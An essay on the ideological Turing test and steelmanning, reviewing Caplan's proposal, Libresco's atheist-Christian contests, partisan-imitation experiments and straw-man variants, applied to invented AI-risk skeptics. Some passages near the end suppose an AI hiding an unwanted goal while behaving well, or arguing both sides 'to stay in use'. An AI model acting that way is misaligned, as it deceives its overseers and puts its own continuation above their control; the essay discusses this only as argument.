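Somin seems to have understood liberal arguments well and failed partly because of his manner. Caplan feared he would fail too, and in a later Econlib post (2011) he listed the questions most likely to expose him. He doesn't follow the news, so a question about a minor scandal would give him away. He can argue for a view he rejects, but he is bad at faking the moods that go with it, especially ambivalence and angst. He is also bad at current slang, so he would find it easier to imitate a liberal of the 1930s.

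A reader complained of "mission creep". Turing had reason to care about performance, the reader said, because he wanted to know whether a machine could have a mind at all, but Caplan wanted to learn whether people can describe their opponents' beliefs without caricature. A person can understand the case for a minimum wage without having heard of this week's scandal.

One item on Caplan's list, however, is about understanding. He worried that when judges asked him for arguments, he would get carried away and argue for things that real believers take for granted. An impostor who gives four careful reasons for something no liberal thinks needs a reason has learned the arguments but not which of them matter to liberals. His mistake would show up as an odd tone, but it comes from misunderstanding what liberals believe.

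Libresco writes that anger is very easy to fake, because in a fight you only need to answer the last thing somebody said and can forget what came before. If she is right, anger is weak evidence that someone is a believer, and Somin could have made his liberal more convincing by adding a few insults, without understanding liberals any better.

Bensinger's version of the standard avoids much of this. In his post arguing against steelmanning, passing someone's test means understanding the substance of their view well enough to describe their beliefs and reasoning correctly, without having to match their slang or temper. This is closer to what most people want from a fair opponent, but it gives up the safeguard of the blind vote, and judges who know they are reading an outsider's description can always find fault with it. An organiser could keep the vote blind by having someone rewrite every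 answer in the same plain style before the judges see them. But the rewriter might remove differences that matter, such as which points a speaker thinks too obvious to argue.

An Econlib reader recalled that Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, had already used an open procedure in public debates. Each debater stated his position, and the opponent then interviewed him and had to restate the position to his satisfaction. Debaters don't have to sound like their opponents in this format, but they must be willing to admit when an opponent has restated their position satisfactorily.

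Somin's case suggests that people can fail the test despite understanding a view. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, argued in January 2014 that people can also pass without understanding it. His Noahpinion post, "Against the Ideological Turing Test", borrows the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to produce sensible Chinese replies. Smith thought following rules would work much better for ideologies than for conversation in general, because an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers.

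Smith gave an example from Austrian economics, a free-market school whose founding axiom is that humans act. If a judge asked why anyone must accept the axiom, he would answer that denying that people act is itself an action, so the denial refutes itself. He took this answer from the Mises Institute's website and said he had no idea what it meant. But he bet that if he changed the wording a little, an Austrian judge might well choose him over a sincere Austrian who hadn't studied the website as carefully.

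He might win that bet if the judge asked only one question. In an example from a reader of the post, Mario asks Luigi whether he is awake, Luigi says no, and Mario announces that he has proved that Luigi never sleeps. A judge could likewise ask whether the argument proves that people always act, or only that they act while denying it. According to the reader, Austrians tend to reply that Ludwig von Mises, the economist behind the axiom, was talking only about purposeful action. Smith's impostor would need to have memorised this reply too, and the answer to the judge's next question. Another reader said that his mathematics exams worked this way, since students could get only so far on memory before the professor changed a problem. An hour of such questions would make Smith's method fairly difficult if the judges asked them well, whereas a signed essay like Somin's wouldn't hinder it at all.

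Smith's other example was the physicist Alan Sokal, who in the 1990s published a deliberately nonsensical article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. Smith thought the editors had acted much like judges in a Turing test. But a reader pointed out that the editors later said they had found the article interesting because a physicist wrote it, and would have rejected it from someone in the humanities. If they were telling the truth, Sokal never passed as one of them, because they knew he was an outsider and were more lenient for it. Somin's readers also knew that Somin was an outsider, but they were stricter with him.

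Smith's objection is stronger against Multicore's statement of the test than against Caplan's. In the entry *Ideological Turing Tests* on LessWrong's wiki, Multicore says that passing is a sign of understanding the opposing ideology "on a deep level". Someone who passed through well-drilled imitation would be a counterexample. Caplan claimed only that passing is a symptom, which can be misleading.

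Smith also complained about how people use the idea in ordinary arguments, where nobody runs the test. He wrote that "I bet you couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test" is a nerdy way of calling someone too dumb to understand, and often a demand that the other person argue in the speaker's vocabulary and from the speaker's premises. This seems right, and it also applies to complaints about invented skeptics. A critic who says an author couldn't pass as a skeptic should be able to name the lines a real skeptic would disown.

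The writer Adam Gurri responded by defending the test's spirit. Smith then added a note to his post saying that he agreed with all of Gurri's points and tended to take this sort of thing literally. He was also happy for people to use an imaginary test to push themselves to understand their opponents. Smith objected to treating a result as a measurement, but not to the test's aim.

### Which believers to imitate

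People who hold the same view argue for it differently, so an impostor's task depends on whom he has to imitate. A writer for the online magazine UnHerd observed that if Caplan hadn't limited himself to people with doctorates, he could easily have found lots of people who don't understand their own side's arguments. An impostor could blend in with them by arguing badly. The writer advises arguing against the other side's most compelling arguments, but he also sees a danger that one can go on dismissing every poor argument as the work of somebody who doesn't count.

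Somin noted a version of this problem among intellectuals. A liberal posing as a libertarian would have to choose between Nozick, who argued from natural rights, and David Friedman, who argues that markets make people better off, and some libertarians could say that either choice got them wrong. An Econlib reader added that outsiders may have a different set of people in mind than the judge does. He thought of libertarians as people who agree with Caplan's blog. But the economist Greg Mankiw has called himself a libertarian too, and as a judge he would find a portrait based on that blog extreme, even though it describes some real libertarians accurately.

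Somin's remedy was to specify beforehand exactly what kind of opponent the impostor is trying to imitate. This is good advice for applying the test to doubts about AI, because real skeptics include both people who say "we can just unplug it" and researchers who think that training won't give systems goals of their own. An author who could pass among the first group might fail among the second, and nobody can judge the result unless the author says which group he had in mind.

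Choosing which kind of opponent the impostor must imitate also means choosing how able the real holders of the view must be. If the organiser admits anyone who holds the view, the impostor can pass with a poor case. If he admits only the ablest few, the impostor has to find the best case that anyone actually makes. This is close to steelmanning, except that the ablest holders still decide whether the impostor has found that case.

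### Hannon's case for understanding

Caplan valued the test as a sign of who is wise and which views are true. In 2020 the philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, gave a reason to care about it that doesn't depend on either claim. Many philosophers defend democracy on the ground that public debate leads citizens towards true beliefs. Hannon doubts this, because there is a good deal of evidence that people who debate politics reason worse and move further apart. But he thinks debate can still help people understand one another, and that this is worthwhile even if nobody's opinions become more accurate.

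For Hannon, understanding someone takes more than listing their opinions. A person has to set aside his own beliefs and desires for a while, imagine having the other person's, and see how the other's choice looks sensible from there. To understand why a man named Harris voted for Donald Trump, we have to identify what Harris found desirable in it and see that goal as good from his point of view. Hannon distinguishes this from the low-level empathy by which people read fear or anger in a face, so on his account an impostor who captures only the mood of a group hasn't understood it.

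Hannon then asks how people could know they had managed this, and offers Caplan's test, renamed the "political Turing test", as a useful heuristic. A Democrat who said that Republicans voted for Trump because they are stupid would fail, as would a Republican who said that Democrats voted for Hillary Clinton because they are elitist. Hannon's version is looser than Caplan's because the candidate may write an essay instead of answering questions, and the judge may be neutral. An essay could let Smith's memoriser pass, and a neutral judge may share the candidate's misconceptions about the people being imitated.

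Hannon expects that people who understood their opponents better would feel less contempt, be able to use a wider range of perspectives, and leave the circles in which everyone agrees with them. He thinks debate can produce this understanding under the right conditions, though he says he hasn't tested this. The evidence he cites includes a Finnish experiment in which people discussed immigration for four hours and came away with more empathy for immigrants, but they had trained moderators and written rules about respect. More recently, *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) examines the link between the test and hostility, and *The ideological turing test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) uses the test to measure open-mindedness.

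He also considers an objection that bears on the test itself. People don't always know why they hold their views, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. Judges can only compare an impostor's reasons with the ones they would give themselves. Suppose some people dismiss a danger because their salaries depend on it. An impostor who said so in their voice would be caught immediately, even if he were right about them. So the test can show whether someone knows how a view looks to those who hold it, but not what caused them to hold it.

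Hannon also warns that we may be unable to imagine the life of someone whose experience has been very different from ours. He adds that understanding a violent extremist too well may be dangerous, since people find it hard to keep a perspective in mind without coming to think it partly appropriate. Trying to understand can also backfire, and here he draws on the philosopher Olivia Bailey, who points out that when we try to make sense of a view and can't, we naturally conclude that it makes no sense. But our imagination may have failed, as it often does with people unlike ourselves, and this has no bearing on whether they are right.

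## What happened when such tests were run

Leah Libresco ran the best-known contests on her blog at the religion site Patheos. She was an atheist when she held the first one, in the summer of 2011. As the Volokh Conspiracy described the plan, fifteen people, some atheists and some Christians, would answer four questions about atheism trying to pass for atheists, then four about Christianity trying to pass for Christians. Each person wrote one honest entry and one fake. Readers gave their own religion and rated every entry as atheist, leaning atheist, leaning Christian or Christian.

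In the first round, 1,133 atheists judged the participants, and the three most convincing were all Christians posing as atheists. The best of them, Kat, convinced 94% of the judges. Libresco, a real atheist, came fourth with 71%, and Michael, another real atheist, convinced only 36%. On average, the judges believed the eight Christians 61.5% of the time and the six real atheists 56%, leaving out one participant listed as an "Atheist Christian".

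The 93 Christians who judged the second round were a little better at telling real Christians from atheists posing as Christians. When the scores in Libresco's *Christian Round Winners* are averaged, these judges believed the real Christians 58.5% of the time and the atheists 49%. The 85 atheists who judged the same entries believed the real Christians 53% of the time and the atheists 55%. Libresco fooled 78% of the Christian judges, a larger share than any real Christian convinced, but two other atheists fooled only about a quarter of them.

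If half the entries had been genuine, these averages would make the Christian judges right about 55% of the time on Christian entries and the atheist judges right about 47% of the time on atheist ones. Neither figure is clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing, because a thousand judges reading the same fifteen entries provide evidence about only fifteen writers. One or two different Christians could have reversed the result.

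Honest entries weren't much more believable than fake ones. Eight of the fourteen writers convinced a larger share of the other side's judges with their fake entry than of their own side's judges with their honest one. Jeannine, a Christian, persuaded 61% of the atheist judges that she was an atheist and 30% of the Christian judges that she was a Christian.

### Why the judges went wrong

Judges relied on clues that were weaker than they thought. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco recalls that one Catholic won easily as an atheist because many atheist judges thought no Christian would like the webcomic SMBC. Caplan, who also voted, said on Econlib that he had taken mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist. He had taken dwelling on the problem of evil as a sign of a fake, because he had rarely heard atheists make much of it. He also wrote that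 he wouldn't claim to be more than 80% certain about any answer.

Libresco attributed the Christians' success partly to her questions for atheists, which had been boring and easy to guess. The next year she asked stranger questions and got more varied answers. Several atheist participants called one another fakes or simply wrong.

Real believers can fail the test because their beliefs are atypical. A reader of Libresco's account recalled a liberal Christian whose honest answers had done poorly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. He reasoned that both a real Christian who wants to be believed and an atheist impostor should write what a typical Christian would say. The contest would then test whether atheists can sound like Christians imitating a stereotype, which is easier than sounding like sincere ones. Libresco replied that she had told participants to be honest in their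 own entries, but another reader answered that honest participants can still choose what to emphasize. An atheist, for example, can truthfully stress his contempt for scholastic philosophy or his love of C. S. Lewis.

Biographical details also affected the judges. The first reader was most confident that a Christian had written the entry containing the words "when I was in seminary", because he didn't think an atheist would dare to pose as a priest, and he was right. Another judge thought the same of a writer who said Christianity had helped them through a drug addiction. Both judges relied on impostors being unwilling to invent such details, which anyone could have done without understanding Christianity any better.

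### Later contests

The Christian judges did better again in 2012. According to Patheos's *Christian Round Winners* (2012), the three highest scorers were all sincere Christians, and 85% to 88% of the Christian judges believed them. Libresco counted only two atheists as successful, with 68% and 60%, and the next atheist scored 38%. But two real Christians scored lowest, with 35% and 21%, and she wondered whether her fairly conservative Christian readers had marked them down.

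In Patheos's *Christian Round Winners* (2013), real Christians took the first three places and atheists the next three. Chana Messinger, who popularized the word "steelmanning", was the atheist who passed best as a Christian, with 33% of the Christian judges rating her very likely to be one. The atheists did worse as judges. In Patheos's *Atheist Round Winners* (2013), two Catholics came first and second, with 42% and 36% of the atheist judges rating them very likely to be atheists. All five real atheists came next, led by Messinger with 28%, and the remaining Christians came last.

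So over three years the Christian judges seem to have spotted impostors slightly better than the atheist judges. We can't tell why from these contests, because the writers and questions changed, and the judges were whichever readers turned up. In Patheos's *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012), Libresco reported that responses fell steeply as readers tired of judging, so later entries had fewer judges than early ones, and she couldn't easily shuffle the order. She also hoped to replace the essays with chat logs, as in Caplan's design.

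The writer Ozy Brennan held a similar contest between supporters and opponents of "social justice", a style of left-wing politics that became prominent through online fights over race and gender. One supporter reported on Amptoons that his entry against social justice came second in its category, convincing 75% of readers, while the winner convinced 85%. Among the entries by real supporters in favour of social justice, his tied for the one readers thought most likely to be fake. He blamed this on having written it briefly and in a hurry.

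### Paying strangers to lie

The people who enter such contests probably like arguing, and may be unusually good at it. A larger trial used ordinary partisans. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, a post on the psychologist Adam Mastroianni's blog Experimental History, reports a study he ran with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols. In 2019 they recruited 902 Democrats and Republicans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each writer to finish either "I'm a Republican because…" or "I'm a Democrat because…" in at least 100 words, so about half had to lie. They promised a bonus to any writer who convinced most readers.

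Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, for a bonus of up to $4. Democrats did no better than chance at telling real Democrats from Republicans posing as Democrats, and Republicans did equally badly with their own party.

The researchers used d-prime, which measures how well readers tell real statements from fakes, separately from any general tendency to answer "real". It is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real statements that readers call real, F is the share of fakes they call real, and z converts each share to a score on the bell curve. If readers call 60% of the real statements and 60% of the fakes real, d-prime is zero, even though they were right about most of the real ones. The actual readers scored near zero, and they said "real" too often.

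Readers judged their own party's statements no more accurately than the other party's, and confident readers weren't more accurate. Strong partisans lied and judged as well as moderates did, and having friends or neighbours in the other party made little difference. Writers couldn't predict how many readers would believe them.

These results are a problem for Caplan's requirement that the judges hold the view themselves. However, a commenter on the post objected that the experiment wasn't really a Turing test, because nobody can tell who wrote the sentence "I am a Republican", and a paragraph isn't much harder to fake. Mastroianni agrees that longer statements or a chance to ask questions might expose more impostors, but he points out that genuine partisans might also look suspicious under questioning.

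An earlier experiment, reported by Mike Yeomans in *The straw man effect* (2022), came out differently. He asked supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health insurance reform, to describe the most common arguments on each side, and rewarded them for doing it well. They had limited ability to imitate their opponents. They also had trouble telling genuine arguments from imitations, as the judges did in the other study. Computer analysis of the text showed that the imitations were usually less extreme than the real arguments. Somin made the same mistake when he wrote as a very calm liberal. Politically sophisticated people described their own side better than others did, but not their opponents' side.

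Perhaps people find it easier to say why someone belongs to a party than to reproduce the arguments about a particular law. Mastroianni suggests that the difference may come from the issues, or from asking people for a list of arguments instead of a whole statement.

### Agreement instead of detection

Brand and colleagues published a third kind of trial in *Cognitive Science* in October 2025. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had turned the ideological Turing test into a formal measure before, though Yeomans had run something close to it. They recruited 600 people in Britain, split evenly between the two sides of three disputes: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons that someone on their own side might offer and three that an opponent might.

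Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing who had written them. The researchers did not ask these raters to identify impostors. An imitation passed if a rater who held the view scored it at least as high as the average score such raters gave genuine arguments, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Writers | View they imitated | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
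|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Veganism | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Leavers | Against Brexit | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Remainers | For Brexit | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

People on each side preferred genuine arguments to imitations in all six cases, but usually by a small margin. The gaps were widest on vaccines, where opponents' imitations of supporters scored three quarters of a point lower than supporters' own arguments.

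Some of the pass rates are generous. Non-vegans rated their own side's arguments 4.49 on average, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass even when a non-vegan was neutral about it. Under a stricter rule that required raters to agree or strongly agree, only 32% of the vegans' imitations passed, while non-vegans imitating vegans stayed at 71%. The paper also doesn't report how often genuine arguments would pass the same test, so it is hard to know whether 54% is good. It notes that readers could see the results as a success or a failure.

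Before anyone rated the arguments, the researchers put them all in the first person and deleted insults. For example, one writer had described vaccine opponents as idiots who think they will become magnetic, and the raters saw "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." This editing stops raters from rejecting an argument because of its tone, but it also removes the contempt that would have given many impostors away.

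The paper treats passing as a measure of open-mindedness, and people who passed thought better of their opponents. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the strict rule disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the lenient rule, the figures were 58% and 56%. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. The vaccine study didn't include these questions. The only large difference therefore depends on the strict rule, which vegans found much harder to pass because non-vegans rarely agree strongly with anything said against veganism.

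The results also counted against Caplan's argument that passing is a sign of having listened. Brand and colleagues expected people who often read about a topic, or discussed it with opponents, to pass more often, but found no evidence of this. Under the strict rule, vegans and non-vegans who did more of either were less likely to pass. The measure was rough, since participants estimated their own habits and some may have read only their own side. Still, the study gives us no reason to assume that a writer who has argued about AI for years can imitate his opponents.

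### Knowing the average opponent

Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt's *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012) is sometimes cited in the same discussions. The psychologists gave Americans a questionnaire about what matters in moral judgement, such as harm, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Some answered for themselves, and others answered as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants generally knew which side cared more about each concern, but exaggerated the difference.

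This tests whether people know a group's average answers. Someone could know exactly how highly conservatives rate loyalty without being able to give one reason why loyalty should override fairness, and someone who could argue for that well might badly overestimate how many conservatives would accept it. Similarly, an author might know what share of AI researchers doubt that AI will escape human control, and still be unable to write a paragraph that any of those doubters would endorse.

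### Computers as judges

Mastroianni and his colleagues also tested whether the real and fake party statements differed at all. Most of the statistical methods they tried did no better than the human readers, but a form of regression was right about 70% of the time. Adding BERT, an early language model that turns text into numbers for another program to classify, improved on that, though the results were still far from perfect. The fakes therefore did differ from the real statements in ways that people missed.

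In May 2024, the researchers also gave ChatGPT 48 of the statements and the same instructions as the human readers. They believe it was running GPT-4. It called too many statements real, even more often than people did, and took an obviously sarcastic one at face value. The trial was very small, and much stronger models have since replaced the one it used. The regression and BERT had an advantage over both ChatGPT and the human readers because they learned from labelled examples. Judges might also improve if they practised on entries and were told who wrote each one, but these trials didn't test that.

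The researchers in that experiment collected the statements before ChatGPT existed, so people wrote all of them. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to stop writers from using a language model to write their statements, or the test would measure how well the model can present the other party's views.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

There is no known organised ideological Turing test on AI risk. The contests and experiments above covered religion, social justice, party politics, health insurance, vaccines, veganism and Brexit, and there are reasons to think doubts about AI would be harder to imitate than views on most of these topics.

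Mastroianni suspects that his impostors did well because everyone hears about Democrats and Republicans all the time. People hear much less about AI skeptics, and a believer may know them mainly from other believers' summaries. Skeptics also disagree with one another, so an impostor can't rely on a few slogans. But their disagreements would also make judging harder, as happened when atheists in Libresco's test accused each other of being fakes.

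Writers in these trials also produced only a paragraph, a few reasons or a handful of answers, and judges could not question them. An invented skeptic may speak for thousands of words and has to respond to objections, which makes a shallow understanding more likely to show. Caplan's hour of live questions would be a better model for such a dialogue.

Passing a short test is therefore weak evidence of understanding. If 90% of people who understand a view pass, and so do 80% of those who don't, then passing multiplies the odds that someone understands the view by only 9/8, while failing halves them.

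The writers in these trials were also trying to be believed, and some were paid for it, whereas someone writing a dialogue usually wants his own side to win. He may be able to write a skeptic whom real skeptics would accept, and still write a foil because the lesson needs one. If a single real skeptic reads the result and says it doesn't sound right, that is weak evidence, since readers in these trials were poor judges of who was genuine, and the confident ones did no better. An objection to a particular claim or step in the argument deserves more weight, because the writer can check it against what skeptics have written.

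## Applying the two standards to a fictional character

In a comment on Caplan's original Econlib post, William H. Stoddard suggested that the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod had already managed something like the ideological Turing test. Stoddard described MacLeod as an avowed Trotskyist who voted Labour, but wrote that the libertarians in his novels argue for their view "in a convincingly libertarian manner". The Libertarian Futurist Society, a volunteer association of fans, had picked two of the novels for its Prometheus Award.

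MacLeod, a man of the left, wrote characters from the other side and won its prize, which is messy evidence that an author may be able to pass the test through a character. According to Grossberg, in *Ideological factions amid high-tech surveillance*, he won three times, for *The Star Fraction* in 1996, *The Stone Canal* in 1998 and *Learning the World* in 2006. The voters weren't just rewarding flattery, since the hero of *The Star Fraction* is a communist mercenary.

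But MacLeod was hardly an outsider to libertarianism. He told Salon in 1999 that he had fallen out with his Trotskyist group, joined the Communist Party in the mid-1980s, come across the Libertarian Alliance, and now agreed with "a lot of libertarian ideas", such as opposition to gun control. In *Anarchies, States, and Utopias*, a Reason interview from about a year later, he called himself "definitely more libertarian than socialist", though war and poverty still troubled him. SF Encyclopedia's *MacLeod, Ken* describes him as avowedly socialist but visibly sympathetic to libertarian thought. Caplan's test is for people who reject the view they are stating, and MacLeod accepted a good part of libertarianism.

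The award is also poor evidence of a pass. Stoddard (2005), in *Defining the Prometheus Awards*, advised the society's voters to look for books concerned with freedom. Such a book may show a free society or warn against an unfree one, and it need not contain any libertarians. The 2003 winner was *Night Watch*, a fantasy novel by Terry Pratchett. In 2018, ten judges picked the finalists and the society's upper-level members then voted (File 770, *2018 Prometheus Award Best Novel Finalists*, 2018). They presumably knew who had written each book, and they had no real libertarians' speeches to compare with the fictional ones. *40 Years of the Prometheus Award* (2019) adds that the society often honours writers far outside conventional American libertarian thought, such as MacLeod. Winning therefore doesn't show that anyone mistook the author for an insider.

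Stoddard's remark is better evidence than the prize. He evidently knew libertarian arguments well, and he found the characters convincing even though he thought MacLeod was a Trotskyist. Somin's readers, by contrast, became warier because they knew his politics. But Stoddard is only one reader, and he was praising an author he liked. As a counterexample, he cited Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*, which he said gets Marxism "hopelessly wrong". He may be right, but under Caplan's rules Marxists would judge that.

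MacLeod seems to have got his libertarians right by reading their philosophers and following the ideas further than admirers usually do. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ken MacLeod interview*, he says that Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* practically forces a reader to imagine how its society would work, or fail to. That led him easily to the libertarian enclave in *The Star Fraction*. He told Salon that he meant the novel to aggravate a tension within libertarianism. Small closed communities can oppress their members, while open ones gradually change into something like the society around them, and he thought libertarians were "quietly banking on" the second outcome. A writer who knew libertarians only from their opponents' jokes probably wouldn't have found that problem. A comparable skeptic in an AI risk dialogue would know which part of his own case worries him.

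### What changes when the speaker is a character

Caplan's judges can question an impostor for an hour, but nobody can question a fictional skeptic. The author also decides what the other speakers ask the skeptic and can make the skeptic concede whenever that helps the argument.

An organiser could test an invented skeptic either by having real skeptics question the author in a chat room or by showing them the character's lines mixed with lines from real people. The results could differ. An author who would do well in the chat room may give his character poor lines because he is in a hurry or wants a joke. Another may copy lines almost word for word from a skeptic's paper, so that they pass even though he couldn't answer a follow-up question about them.

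Most readers know a fictional skeptic only through his lines, which depend on what the other characters ask him. If they ask only about unplugging an AI, he will talk only about that. Real skeptics may find nothing wrong with his answers and still not know what he would have said about training.

### Weak men and hollow men

*Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) analysed a new form of the straw man fallacy. In the "representation form", as Ribeiro (2008) summarizes it in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, a critic misrepresents the strength of an opponent's argument. In the "selection form", the critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the strength of the opposition as a whole. The selection form soon got the shorter name "weak man", a term credited to Talisse in a magazine article he wrote with Yvonne Raley, which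 The Non Sequitur quotes in its blog post *The weak man*.

Aikin and Casey define the weak man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). The critic picks the weakest of an opponent's actual arguments, defeats it, and then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the opponent or his case. In their example, Serenity favours local food because it doesn't depend on fertilizer made with a lot of petroleum, doesn't travel far and supports local farmers. Archer replies that the fuel saved on transport is tiny and that the whole movement is therefore "loco". He may be right about the fuel, but he doesn't address the fertilizer or the farmers.

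Aikin and Casey added the hollow man in 2011. In a hollow man, the critic makes up a silly position, attributes it to a vaguely defined but supposedly real opponent, refutes it, and suggests that the other side isn't worth talking to. They say the phrase "some say" is often a sign of one. Their example is the columnist Peggy Noonan, who in 2012 wrote out the private reasoning of "some left-wing men" without naming any of them. Writers who create composite skeptics should be particularly careful to avoid this.

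Yudkowsky's remark that steelmanning usually ends up as weakmanning is slightly imprecise by these definitions. A critic who makes up a poor argument for his opponents and sincerely thinks it is their best has produced something closer to a hollow man, though without the contempt.

Aikin and Casey think none of these moves is always a fallacy. A music teacher may tell a student that his playing sounds like a tortured cat, and logic textbooks are full of arguments that few sensible people would make. Aikin and Casey object to using the weak version to close the discussion too early, or to suggest unfairly that the opponent is incompetent. So we can't call a weak skeptic in a dialogue unfair until we have looked at how the author uses the skeptic's defeat.

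### Four skeptics on one question

An author can write a strong objection that nobody holds, or a weak one that people do hold. The table lists four things an invented skeptic might say about whether trained AI systems will acquire goals that nobody wanted.

| | Somebody holds it | Nobody is known to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | "Countless programs would fit the training data and fail on everything else, yet trained networks usually cope well with new cases. So you can't show that a system will get a bad goal just by pointing out that countless bad goals would fit its training." | "Developers train the same system to argue for the plaintiff and then for the defendant. A fixed goal of its own would get in the way half the time, so training should favour systems that take up any goal they are given and then drop it." |
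| **Weak** | "A language model only predicts the next word, so it can't have goals." | "The engineers are polite people, so the systems they train will be polite too." |

The line about countless programs challenges a central step in the case for AI risk, the inference that training could produce a bad goal because many goals fit it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in a 2024 essay, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". A believer can reply that a system with a hidden goal might also behave well in new cases, for as long as doing so served that goal. The line should pass the ideological Turing test among skeptics who know the subject. It is also a reasonable candidate for a steelman, although people could argue about whether it is the strongest objection.

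Many people say that a language model only predicts the next word. This is a weak argument, because a chess program only picks the next move, yet it picks moves that help it win the game. An author whose character made the argument in the right tone might pass an ideological Turing test judged by people who believe it, but he would not have steelmanned the skeptics' position. If he presented it as skeptics' best argument, it would be a weak man.

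The courtroom argument was invented for this example. It is a decent argument because it gives a reason why training would remove unwanted goals, rather than merely doubting that they exist. A believer would have to answer it, perhaps by saying that a system that understood its situation might argue both sides well to stay in use. An author who offered it could fairly claim to be steelmanning. Whether it passes the ideological Turing test depends on how people run the test. Brand and colleagues had raters score how much they agreed with each argument, and skeptics might well agree with this one. Under Bensinger's version, it fails because it doesn't describe anyone's actual reasoning. Its place in the table is provisional, since someone may already have made the argument.

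An author who credits real skeptics with the courtroom argument is also unfair to their critics. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a similar case. Eric Cantor, a Republican congressman, falsely denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by saying that taxes fell overall under Reagan. That is a better claim, but Cantor didn't make it, and the defense made the interviewer look as if she had missed the point when she had the facts right. Similarly, if an author replaces the skeptics' argument about the next word with the one about courtrooms, everyone who answered the original argument seems to have been attacking a straw man.

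The line about polite engineers meets neither standard. It may be a hollow man, but some people do argue that systems trained on human writing will absorb human values. If the author had them in mind, the line is a straw man of a much better argument. Readers can't tell which it is from the line alone.

The two standards can also conflict. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger suggests practising the test by focusing on people's *less* plausible claims. An author who follows this advice will sometimes have to give a skeptic a weaker argument than the one the author had ready.

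### Should an invented skeptic have to pass?

There is an argument that he should, at least when the author wants readers to come away thinking that the doubts about AI risk are mistaken:

1. By having the skeptic lose, the author invites readers to conclude that the skeptic's doubt fails in general, and not only when this character expresses it.
2. Readers are entitled to conclude this only if the character voices the objections that real skeptics hold, or the best objections there are.
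3. An author who couldn't pass as a skeptic has probably not voiced them.

So an author who couldn't pass the ideological Turing test shouldn't invite readers to draw that conclusion. On this argument, passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an author who could pass may still choose to write a weak character.

Defenders of foils would reject the first step, saying that a foil is there to teach and that nobody should take his defeat as a verdict on anyone else. Yudkowsky's Ponzi spokesperson teaches readers that past returns don't guarantee future ones, which is true whatever skeptics of AI risk believe. I think this reply succeeds for a dialogue that sticks to its lesson. But readers usually assume a writer has picked an opponent worth answering. One commenter on The Non Sequitur suggested that rejecting a claim after refuting a single argument for it implies that there are no others.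 An author can easily cancel this implication by having a character mention a better objection that the dialogue won't address.

Labelling a caricature helps, but it can still mislead, because a label that warns readers about exaggeration doesn't tell them what the author left out. A cartoonist can enlarge a politician's nose because everyone has seen the real one. According to another comment on the same post, Talisse's paper makes the similar point that the weak man works only on an audience that doesn't know the opposition's best arguments. A newcomer to the subject may take a caricature of a skeptic for a fair sample, even if a well-read skeptic would enjoy it. In the chapter *Straw man* (2017), Aikin and Casey add that straw men can have lasting effects on the communities that find them convincing. This could happen on a forum whose members mostly meet skeptics as comic characters, though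 that is a guess.

An argument's soundness doesn't depend on whom it answers, but that would defeat the second step only if the case for AI risk were a proof. The conclusion instead depends on how likely several disputed claims are, and an objection nobody mentions can still be right.

Suppose a reader knows five independent objections, gives each a 30% chance of being right, and believes that any one of them would be enough to make AI safe. The chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. A dialogue that completely refutes one of them should raise the reader's estimate of the danger to 24%. If the reader also knows a sixth objection, with a 2% chance of being right, refuting that one instead raises the estimate only from 16.5% to 16.8%, even if the refutation is just as sound and the author is just as pleased with it.

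Another reply to the second step is that real skeptics make weak arguments, so an author who writes a weak skeptic may only be reporting what he has heard. Caplan defends something like this in *The Straw Man Straw Man*. He grants that criticizing a group for a foolish position that no member holds is straw manning. If some, many or most members hold it, he thinks the criticism is unfair only when the critic exaggerates how many do. If most hold it, "the fault is theirs for holding it, not yours for exposing it."

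This is fair, but Caplan also says that making or rejecting the charge requires studying public opinion, and few dialogue writers conduct surveys. Survey results would presumably depend on whom they asked, since the remark about the next word is probably much more common among the public than among people who train language models. The LessWrong post *What are the limits of the weak man?* describes the worst kind of weak man as a terrible argument held by a few unrepresentative people, which became prominent only because the other side wanted something easy to defeat.

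Even an accurate survey would only show that the author had been fair to skeptics as a group. If nine skeptics in ten argue from next-word prediction and the tenth argues from how trained networks generalise, an author who refutes the nine has shown that most skeptics have a bad reason for their view, but not that AI is dangerous, because the tenth may be right. So the "or" in the second step covers two different conclusions. An author has to answer the common arguments to show that skeptics reason badly, and the best argument to show that their doubt is mistaken. A reader of The Non Sequitur asked whether a popular book should refute the best version of an argument or the version that persuades most people. A long dialogue can do both, and the author of a short one should say which he is attempting.

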